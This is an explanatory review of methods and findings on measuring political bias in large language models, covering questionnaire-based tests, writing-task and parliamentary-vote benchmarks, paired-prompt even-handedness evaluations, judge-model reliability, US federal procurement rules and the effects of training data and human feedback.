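Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, gave the model a partly completed questionnaire. The prompt contains 60 Smartvote questions with the real yes/no answers of one member of the Swiss parliament, and the model predicts that person's answer to one more. The researchers repeated this for 192 members and seven statements about values. If $\hat p_i$ is the model's probability of "yes" for member *i*, and $A_i$ is 1 if the member really said yes and 0 otherwise, the bias on a statement is

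$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i.$$

The neutral point is therefore the members' own average, so the researcher doesn't have to trust a quiz's zero.

To test stability, they reworded each statement in 50 ways and measured the standard deviation of the bias, given here in percentage points. The middle column shows the results of a check in which the 60 answers in the prompt were random.

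| Post-trained model | No context | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

For the smallest Llama model, random answers helped almost as much as real ones, so most of its gain came from seeing the expected format. Only the larger Llama models clearly benefited from the content of the real answers. The base version of OLMo 7B had the lowest deviation of all, 1.9 points, because it answered "no" every time, so its result was reliable but didn't measure political lean.

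Larger models had less bias. The average size of the bias was 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 9 for the 70B version and 5 for the 405B version. When Haller and colleagues sorted the statements into liberal and conservative ones, only GPT-3.5 had a consistent lean, which was liberal. The task differs from those in the many studies that find a left lean, so the results may not conflict. As with persona answers, a model that predicts other people's answers well will have low bias here whatever its default answers are. They acknowledge that a model with a low score may still be biased when it has no context.

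### Separating refusal from lean

Forced-choice tests score a model that declines to take sides as if it had taken one. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) measured declining to take sides separately from taking one. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each exam question is and how well it separates strong from weak students, so questions don't all count equally.

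The first stage covers refusal. The probability that a model declines to take a position on statement *i* is

$$P(\text{declines})=\frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}{1+e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}},$$

where θ is the model's general tendency to decline. The number $\beta_i$ is the level of θ at which a model declines half the time, and $\alpha_i$ sets how sharply the statement separates evasive models from outspoken ones. For a model one unit above $\beta_i$, the probability is 88% if $\alpha_i$ is 2 but only 62% if it is 0.5. The second stage uses only the answers that take a position. It estimates a separate θ for left or right, and doesn't assume that the step from "disagree" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

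To calibrate the scale, Wachter and colleagues trained left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.2 1B. All six models responded in free text to 105 statements, and another model sorted the responses.

| Version | GPT-3.5, declined | Llama 3.2 1B, declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 55.0% |
| Left-wing | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Right-wing | 1.7% | 12.6% |

When the original models did take a position, they scored between their left-wing and right-wing versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies exaggerated the bias of ordinary chatbots.

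The refusal rates support part of that conclusion. A quiz that forces GPT-3.5 to answer would attribute to it more than 90 opinions that it did not otherwise express. The evidence on lean is much weaker. GPT-3.5's lean score is based on about 8 of the 105 statements per run, and a model can fall between two partisan extremes while being well to the left of the public. Wachter and colleagues also gave the partisan versions a standing instruction to reflect left-wing or conservative values, so training alone may not explain why they answered so readily. Each statement had 630 responses, but they came from only six models. Item response theory normally relies on many different respondents, which repeated answers from one model do not provide. Wachter and colleagues call the work a pilot study.

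### When many quizzes agree

The main defence of the quizzes is that they mostly give the same result. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave eleven of them to 24 chatbots, ten times each. On the Political Compass Test, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one. On 8 Values, they scored closer to equality, internationalism, liberty and progress than to their opposites. The voting-advice quiz iSideWith matched them with the Democrats and Greens in the United States, and with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin in the United Kingdom. Rozado replied to Röttger and colleagues that results which consistently lean the same way are not unstable. Other researchers have relied on this argument, including in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which cites it as a reason to trust the Political Compass Test.

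Rozado also found that scores varied little between runs, with a median standard deviation of 8% of the average score. This is compatible with the large swings that Röttger and colleagues reported, because they used one wording for a whole test. Rozado drew a new wording at random for every question, so each run contained a similar mixture of wordings and their effects largely cancelled out.

Agreement between quizzes is good evidence against pure chance. It is much weaker evidence against errors that the quizzes share. If the errors of *k* quizzes have a correlation of ρ with one another, together they are worth only

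$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent quizzes. With a correlation of 0.5, eleven quizzes are worth 1.8. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but there are reasons to expect one. The quizzes ask about similar topics in similar short statements. Rozado's prompts pushed the models to choose an option and asked again, up to ten times, if they didn't. GPT-4 gave no valid answer a third of the time, usually because it said it had no political preferences. The same model, GPT-3.5, also interpreted all the answers, although it agreed with Rozado's own reading 93% of the time. Political Compass and 8 Values scores even react to some of the same disturbances, since both can shift after fine-tuning on text with no political content, according to Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*.

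Rozado argues that a preference for certain answer options can't explain the result, because random answers land near the centre of the quizzes. That check doesn't rule out agreement bias. In the ten-statement example, random answers also average zero, but a model that always agrees scores four points left. The Nolan Test, however, classified most of the models as centrists, and Rozado could not explain why.

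Tests with reversed or balanced statements would rule out agreement bias, and free-text answers would show whether the lean depends on a forced choice. The economic half of the Political Compass Test is balanced, so the average of −3.69 can't come from agreeing with everything. *Navigating the digital spectrum* still found a left lean after cancelling the effects of option order and correcting for the imbalance among social statements. Faulborn and colleagues also found it with reversed statements, free text and a different questionnaire. Agreement bias alone therefore doesn't explain the left lean of post-trained models, although it can distort how large the lean appears.

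The tests' shared format could still be a common cause of their results. In nearly all of them, the model responds to a single sentence that takes a side, and Rozado accepts that forcing a choice from fixed options is a valid concern. Users more often ask a chatbot to explain an issue or write something, and a lean measured with one-sentence statements may not carry over to those tasks.

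## Tests based on writing tasks, votes and readers' judgements

Several newer tests imitate real requests to chatbots, and others take their material from parliaments instead of quizzes. Each test needs a way to score the output and a definition of neutral. Many rely on a model judge, a language model that rates the slant of another model's text.

| Test | What the model receives | Who scores the output | What counts as neutral |
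|---|---|---|---|
| Writing requests | A request for a text about an issue | A model judge | Text that describes the issue or balances both sides |
| Parliamentary votes | A real motion to vote on | Software that compares the votes with the parties' votes | No fixed point, only a position among the parties |
| Legislators' language | Requests for policy ideas and comments on politicians | Software that counts phrases | Equal similarity to both parties' speeches |
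| Readers' ratings | A political question | Members of the public from both parties | An answer that readers don't see as slanted |
| Paired requests | The same task from two opposing sides | A model judge | Equally good help for both sides |

### Writing requests

IssueBench (Röttger et al., 2026) is a collection of 3,916 writing templates derived from real requests to chatbots. Each template has a gap for the issue, as in "Write a press release on X". For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology translated 77 of the templates into Swedish and combined them with 107 policy propositions, most of them from three Swedish voting-advice quizzes. Each combination had a neutral, a supportive and an opposing form, which made 24,717 prompts for each of six models. The models returned 146,350 usable texts in July and August 2026.

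The model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into six categories. A text that only supported the proposition scored 2 and one that mostly supported it scored 1. Neutral or ambivalent text scored 0, and opposing texts scored −1 or −2. The researchers left refusals out of the average. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts that only supported the idea, 1 that mostly supported it, 25 neutral ones, 17 that mostly opposed it and 20 that only opposed it. It refused three times. Its score was

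$$\frac{2(11)+1(1)+0(25)-1(17)-2(20)}{74}=-0.46.$$

The other five models averaged 0.83.

The models tended to support whatever proposition the prompt contained. With the neutral prompts, no model opposed any of the 107 propositions in half or more of its texts. The five models that favoured a third legal gender also averaged 0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, which points the other way politically. The prompts may be partly responsible, since the researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites support. The effect resembles agreement bias in a quiz, so a model's score on one proposition is a poor guide to its politics.

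Comparisons between models are safer because all six received the same prompts. Grok scored 1.92 on repealing the act, so it was more conservative than the others on both gender propositions, even though the conservative answer is to agree with one and disagree with the other.

The researchers also measured the average distance between each model's scores and the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats had the smallest average distance from all six models. But after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found that no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

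This distance is hard to interpret for a balanced model. Parties' positions are scored −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that always writes neutral text scores 0, which is 1 point from a party that mildly agrees or disagrees and 2 points from a party that strongly agrees or disagrees. Its closest party is therefore the one with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics.

### Votes in parliament

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* had models vote on 2,701 real motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. The prompt contained only the part of a motion that proposes an action, because the rest often argues for it. The models had to answer "for" or "against", or could abstain in the Spanish test. The researchers collected the motions by period instead of by topic, so the selection did not depend on a quiz maker's choice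 of issues.

To place the models on a political map, the researchers used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate Europe's parties. One axis runs from the economic left to the right, and the other from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts parties' expert ratings from their votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings from its votes, the predictions explained 81% to 97% of the variation in the ratings.

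In all three countries, the models clustered in the centre or left of it, far from the conservative right. A single left-right score can mislead, as the Dutch results show. The models fell in the same range as the centre-left parties on economics, but on culture they scored about 5 to 6, closer to the Christian democrats than to the progressive parties, which score 1 to 2.

Most of these votes had no neutral option, so the test measures which parties a model resembles when it has to take a side. Agreement bias can also affect the comparison, since a model that votes for everything will agree most with the parties that support the most motions. The regression was fitted to at most 15 parties per country. The models were also small or old, such as GPT-3.5 and open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results don't describe today's leading chatbots.

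### The language of legislators

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, borrowed a method from research on newspapers. Rozado listed 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans do, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans use more, such as "balanced budget". The models wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. If *M*, *D* and *R* are the frequencies of these phrases in the model's text, Democrats' speeches and Republicans' speeches, the score is

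$$\text{Slant}=\text{JSD}(M,D)-\text{JSD}(M,R),$$

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that Wu and colleagues used. A negative score means the model's language is closer to the Democrats'.

As a check, Rozado counted phrases in a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated at 0.80 with the outlets' ratings from AllSides, a company that rates media bias.

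All the chatbots wrote more like Democrats than Republicans. Base models did too, but much less. A chatbot that Rozado had trained to be right-wing used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that some Democratic phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English. If so, text with no political slant would score left of zero. The gap between chatbots and base models is better evidence than the scores themselves, because everyday usage should affect both.

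Rozado added three other measures. A language model classified the policy recommendations, automated ratings were used to compare the models' tone towards 290 left- and right-leaning public figures, and the models took three political quizzes. Chatbots scored left of centre on all of them, and agreement between such different measures is stronger evidence than agreement between similar quizzes.

### Ratings by readers

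*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford. They put more than two dozen political questions to chatbots and asked a representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether the answers appeared slanted. Respondents preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party's position.

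Under this standard, an answer is neutral if readers from both parties see no slant in it. This differs from Stray and colleagues' standard of equal approval, because readers can find an answer unslanted and still dislike it. Readers' ratings avoid the bias of a model judge and don't require a researcher to decide which arguments are left-wing. But they measure perception, so an accurate statement may look slanted to people whose party disputes it. Collecting new ratings for every new model is also expensive.

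### Paired requests from opposite sides

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contains two requests for the same kind of help, made from opposing political sides, such as an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and one defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. A pair fails if, for example, one side gets three careful paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points.

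Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score, at 97%, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 Maverick (66%). Anthropic tested the Claude models with their system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation), which told them to be politically even-handed, but it tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the result.

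The judge also checked whether each response acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. So a model can score about 95% on even-handedness even if most of its responses give only one side, as long as it treats both sides this way. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

Anthropic has continued to publish such results, reporting scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an April 2026 update. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also has a section on political even-handedness.

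OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a related test with about 500 questions. For each of 100 topics, the company wrote one neutral question, a mildly liberal and a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged version of each. One charged question asks why the military isn't being used to stop an "invasion" at the border. A version of GPT-5 judged the answers on five kinds of bias:

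- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing without good reason

The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and a lower score means less bias. OpenAI reported 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and scores about 30% lower for the GPT-5 models. Bias was rare on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to show ideal behaviour didn't score 0 either.

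OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and code. If one response in a thousand were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones.

Each firm wrote its own definition of neutrality, developed its models to meet it, and used one of those models as the main judge. The scores therefore measure how well a model meets its maker's standard. Finding out whether users on either side would consider its answers fair requires ratings from those users.

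### Two results for ChatGPT that seem to conflict

In June 2026, the Washington Post reported that 80% of the answers from the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT contained only left-leaning arguments. In October, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) announced the results of the Swedish test, which differed from the Post's in almost every respect. GPT mostly wrote neutral and balanced text in that test.

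| | Schaul, Washington Post | *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | More than two dozen U.S. questions | 107 Swedish propositions |
| Task | Answer a question in at most 30 words | Write one of 77 kinds of text, up to 1,024 tokens |
| Scorer | A reporter | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Categories | Left, right or both | For, against or neutral towards the proposition |
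| Result for GPT | 80% of answers only left-leaning | Neutral text in at least half of cases on 77 issues |

The 30-word limit probably explains part of the difference, because it leaves little room for a second argument. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context. But the limit doesn't force a model to take a side. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, according to The Decoder. The OpenAI model, which The Decoder identifies as GPT-5.5, gave verdicts instead.

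The tasks also invite different responses. In one question, the Post asked whether the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision on corporate election spending should stand, and the model said it should be overturned. A request for an analysis or a news article is more likely to produce an account of the debate.

The Swedish study's results also depend on its scoring. Its neutral category includes text that is merely descriptive or unclear, and an issue counts as neutral if half of the texts about it are. GPT could therefore count as neutral on 77 of the 107 issues even if only 36% of its texts were neutral (half of 77, divided by 107). Unlike the reporter's categories, the study's don't distinguish left from right.

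The fourth difference is the country. According to the Swedish researchers, IssueBench found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans in the United States. They suggest that the results differ partly because Swedish politics is further left on taxes and welfare. The same text can then be left-wing by American standards but unremarkable in Sweden. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown. OpenAI told the Post it couldn't replicate the findings. The Post had asked each question five times and found the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments relatively stable.

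The next table compares recent results for the main commercial models. The paired scores come from Anthropic's own tests.

| Model family | Washington Post, June 2026 | Swedish issues with mostly neutral text | Paired requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 80% of answers only left-leaning | 77 of 107 | 89% (GPT-5) |
| Gemini | Both sides in 93% of answers | 43 of 107 | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Claude | Both sides less often than Gemini | 31 of 107 | 96% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
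| DeepSeek | Nearly as left-leaning as GPT | 11 of 107 | not tested |
| Grok | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but still more left than right | 9 of 107 | 96% (Grok 4) |

GPT was the most one-sided model in the Post's test but the most neutral in the Swedish one. Grok was to the right of the other models in both tests. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, links this to Elon Musk's stated wish to bring Grok closer to his own views. Gemini did well in both tests of U.S. politics, although Rozado's combined ranking from January 2025 placed two older Gemini models among the most biased.

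The social media site Gab promotes its model Arya as having conservative principles, but in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. In Denmark, researchers gave popular models a candidate quiz from the 2022 election and found them centrist or left of centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). When asked whom to vote for, the most popular chatbots all tended to favour certain parties.

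### Answers that depend on who is asking

All these scores describe answers that models give without information about the user, but real users reveal their politics through their wording and what they have told a chatbot before. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They found that the models' answers moved towards the side the prompt suggested, an effect they call ideological mimicry.

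One test used two versions of each question, one in each side's vocabulary, with terms such as "undocumented migrants" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The models' positions differed between versions by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The wording change reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed commercial ones.

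Building a political assumption into the question had a larger average effect, 1.14 points. Not all of this is a change of position, because a model can consistently accept both that immigration puts pressure on public services and that it helps the economy grow.

The researchers also added a short biography of the user. Every model with enough data moved in the liberal direction when the biography described the user as liberal, and in the conservative direction when it described the user as conservative. The user's stated ideology had much more influence than race, gender, age or education.

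For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, during the last days before the November midterms. A browser extension sent each question four times from the user's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two model judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side), without information on which answers had used memory.

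ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from this ordinary variation. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the ratings with memory and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the ratings without it, the effect for one user and question is

$$E=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}|P_i-T_j|-\frac{|P_1-P_2|+|T_1-T_2|}{2}.$$

The average effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. Some individual changes were much larger. For example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on. The researchers describe the results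 as preliminary.

The average shift is small, much smaller than one would expect from the biographies, which stated the user's politics outright, perhaps because ChatGPT's memory of a typical user contains few political clues. The direction of the shift still matters for testing, because a model that leans left for liberals and equally far right for conservatives has an average lean of zero. It can also pass a paired test, because both sides get equally good help. A test has to compare answers to different users to detect this, and OpenAI's does so in part by penalising answers that amplify the user's view.

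### The biases of model judges

A model judge can read 100,000 texts in the time a person reads a few hundred, but its ratings depend on where it places the political centre. If it rates left-leaning text as neutral, it will place every text further right than it is. Like a misplaced zero point on a quiz, a constant bias of this kind cancels out when comparing two texts rated by the same judge. This helps the Princeton audit, which compares answers with and without memory, but the bias would still distort a claim that a model is neutral in absolute terms.

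A judge's bias may also vary with the text. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 judged 250 prompts. GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses when one was polite but avoided the task, or when one side got a clearly more persuasive text. Claude failed such pairs. The judges gave different weight to parts of the same instructions, so neither was obviously mistaken, but the choice of judge changed Llama 4's score.

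Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual even-handedness ratings, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. Most pairs pass, however, which makes agreement easy. If each judge passes 90% of pairs at random, they agree on

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$$

of them. An agreement of 92% is therefore just over halfway between chance and perfection. Across whole models, the two judges' even-handedness scores had a correlation of 0.86. That figure is based on only six models, and Llama 4's very low score could account for much of it.

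Agreement between judges also can't reveal a bias they share, and two judges may share one because developers train their models on similar text and in similar ways. Human checks can reveal such a bias, but they are often limited. For the Post's repeated questions, a small OpenAI model matched the reporter's categories in 98% of cases, which shows that it had learned one person's view of left and right. The Swedish team has set aside 540 texts for two people to code but has not finished that check.

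A judge may also favour models that resemble it. In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Claude scored Gemini and Grok slightly higher than the Claude models, so it did not simply favour its own family. But Anthropic trained Claude towards a particular style of balance, and a Claude judge probably treats that style as neutral. A second judge from the same company adds little independent evidence, since Anthropic found that two Claude judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation above 0.99.

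### What U.S. federal rules require

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo implementing President Trump's executive order of July 2025, sets two principles for AI that federal agencies buy. Truth-seeking requires a language model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires it to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

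Since December 11, 2025, agencies have had to include these principles in every new order for a language model. Where practicable, they should also add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. National security systems are exempt. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff to include the requirements in their planning and solicitations. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise.

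At a minimum, agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a document describing the model, the system or its data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

None of these is a test of political slant. An agency that wants more assurance, for example about a chatbot for the public, may also request the vendor's bias evaluations and an explanation of how the vendor ran them. The memo's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics, the design Anthropic uses. Agencies should also make the requirements a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

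The memo doesn't name a required test or a passing score, so no result can certify that a model complies. A good result on paired requests is relevant evidence, but it covers only part of the rules. The ban on building in partisan judgments depends on the developer's intentions, and a left-leaning score could come from either a deliberate choice or a side effect of training. System prompts and records of how the vendor trained the model would be better evidence, and agencies may request information about both.

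Tests of balance also don't measure truthfulness. Gemini gave arguments for both sides even when the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The Post's test rewards this, but giving both sides of a question with a factual answer could violate the truth-seeking principle.

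## How human feedback and partisan text shift a model's politics

Post-training can shift a model's politics unintentionally, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can shift them deliberately. Researchers study the unintended shifts by comparing base models with post-trained ones, and the deliberate shifts by training models on partisan text.

### Base models and feedback-trained models in OpinionQA

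In the 2023 OpinionQA experiment, Santurkar and colleagues asked nine models 1,498 questions from 15 Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 U.S. demographic groups. All nine models are now obsolete. Four were base models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and the other five had further training, mostly with human feedback, meant to bring them closer to what people want.

The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics. The answers from OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The table gives alignment scores, where 1 is a perfect match with the group's answers.

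| Group | davinci (OpenAI, base) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, feedback) | j1-grande (AI21, base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

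OpenAI's base model, davinci, matched very conservative and very liberal people about equally well. Its feedback-trained model, text-davinci-003, matched very liberal people better than very conservative people, by 0.050, but it matched both groups worse than davinci did. The average score for the two groups fell by 0.084, while the gap between them moved by only 0.054 in the liberals' favour. So the model also became less like the public in general. Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the whole U.S. public than any of the nine models was.

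Overconfidence probably explains much of the general loss. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave a single option a probability above 0.99. Suppose 70% of liberals and 30% of conservatives answer "yes" to a yes/no question. A base model that answers "yes" 60% of the time has an alignment of 0.9 with liberals and 0.7 with conservatives. If feedback training makes it answer "yes" every time, the scores fall to 0.7 and 0.3. The gap between them doubles, although the model still favours the same answer. Part of an apparent move to the left can therefore come from a model becoming more certain of answers it already slightly favoured.

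The base model davinci's equal match with both extremes is weak evidence that it was politically balanced, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that base models of this period gave nearly uniform answers once option order was averaged out. The later models' lean also varied by subject. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives.

AI21's models changed much less. The gap between how well they matched very liberal and very conservative people changed by 0.029, about half as much as for OpenAI's models, and the feedback-trained model still matched people on low incomes best. Human feedback evidently doesn't have one fixed political effect. The comparison is rough because AI21 published too little about j1-grande to rule out that it had already had some post-training.

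### Raters, instructions and truth

One explanation for the shift is that a model picks up the opinions of the people who rate its answers. OpenAI described the raters for an earlier project, InstructGPT, as mostly young, college-educated, and white or Southeast Asian. Almost none were 65 or older, and that age group was one of the groups that all nine models matched poorly. Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance but don't claim it proves the explanation, because OpenAI has not disclosed the raters or data behind its commercial models. A direct test would train the same base model twice, with the same instructions but politically different raters.

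The instructions given to raters may matter as much as the raters themselves. Rozado suggests that these instructions, or cultural norms the raters take for granted, could produce a lean that no one intended. For example, a nonpartisan rule against demeaning answers excludes more of one side's usual answers than the other's on some questions. Rozado also considers whether other developers copied the lean by training on ChatGPT's output, but doubts that this could account for all 24 chatbots in the quiz study.

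*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) claims that aligning a model, that is, training it to behave as its developers intend, inevitably makes it lean left. Several experiments have moved models to the right by fine-tuning them, so the claim can only apply to the usual goals of alignment, such as harmlessness and honesty.

Developers who use human feedback often begin by training a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a response. They then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) gave reward models 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all scored the left-wing statements higher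 on average.

The researchers then trained their own reward models to score true statements higher than false ones. They used three sizes of the Pythia base model and four datasets, covering science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones.

Fulay and colleagues tested two possible causes of the lean. The first was political content in the training data, but this made up only about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and they had removed what they found. The second was wording that false statements and right-wing statements happened to share, such as more frequent use of "not". If shared wording were the cause, a very simple model that learned only from short word sequences should have shown the same lean. It did for the everyday facts but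 not for the other three datasets.

The lean varied by topic. The next table, calculated from the study's regression, shows how much higher the reward models scored right-wing statements than left-wing ones. The two columns are on different scales, so only the signs and the order within a column are comparable.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
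| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Accuracy alone is not a good explanation for the reward models' preference for left-wing statements. If it were, climate change should stand out in the right-hand column, since it is the topic with the most settled science. But the effect is three times as large for labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The cause remains unknown, but the statement pairs could play a part, since GPT-3.5 wrote all of them, and if it writes more convincingly for the left, any reward model would appear to lean that way.

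### Newer base models and their chatbots

Post-training might also amplify a lean that the base model already has. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, could look for this in OLMo 3 because its training data and intermediate versions are public. They sampled documents from the training data of OLMo 3 and two other models, and had two language models label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

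| Training data | Used for | Left- or right-leaning documents | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pre-training | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pre-training | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| Example responses | OLMo 3, first stage of post-training | 2.6% | 6.28 |
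| Preferred and rejected responses | OLMo 3, second stage of post-training | 2.3% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning text outnumbered right-leaning text in every dataset. The post-training data contained less political text than the pre-training data, but that text was more one-sided. The labels were more likely to miss left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. Since Pythia was trained on The Pile, the lean of Fulay and colleagues' reward models could also have started in pre-training.

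Ceron and colleagues then measured the models' own positions with 239 statements from European voting-advice quizzes. Each statement had 72 versions, including negated and reversed ones, and each version got 30 answers. The base version of OLMo 3 leaned the same way as its post-trained versions, for instance towards environmental protection and a larger welfare state. The base version's answers were less consistent, and it had no clear position in two of the eight policy areas.

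Across the eight areas, each OLMo 3 version's positions correlated strongly with those in its training data, at 0.91 to 0.96. As Ceron and colleagues acknowledge, these correlations don't establish that the data caused the lean. The different pre-training datasets also correlated with one another, at an average of 0.96, so a model would have appeared to match almost any of them, including those it wasn't trained on. Establishing a cause would require changing the balance of the data and training the model again.

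Other comparisons show less of a shift. Haller and colleagues had models complete real politicians' questionnaires and found that post-training usually had a small effect. The average size of the bias in Llama 3.1 70B was 9.2 percentage points before post-training and 9.4 after, although the bias reversed on some questions. On whether it is best for a child when one parent stays at home full-time, the base model overestimated the politicians' agreement by 21 points and the post-trained model underestimated it by 27. The average bias of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 12.8 to 28.7 points, but the largest change was on the benefits of digitalisation, which is not much of a left-right issue.

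Five older base models scored near the political centre on Rozado's quizzes, but random answers also score there. Rozado calls the result inconclusive. On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, and the software's interpretations of responses matched a human reader's only 56% of the time.

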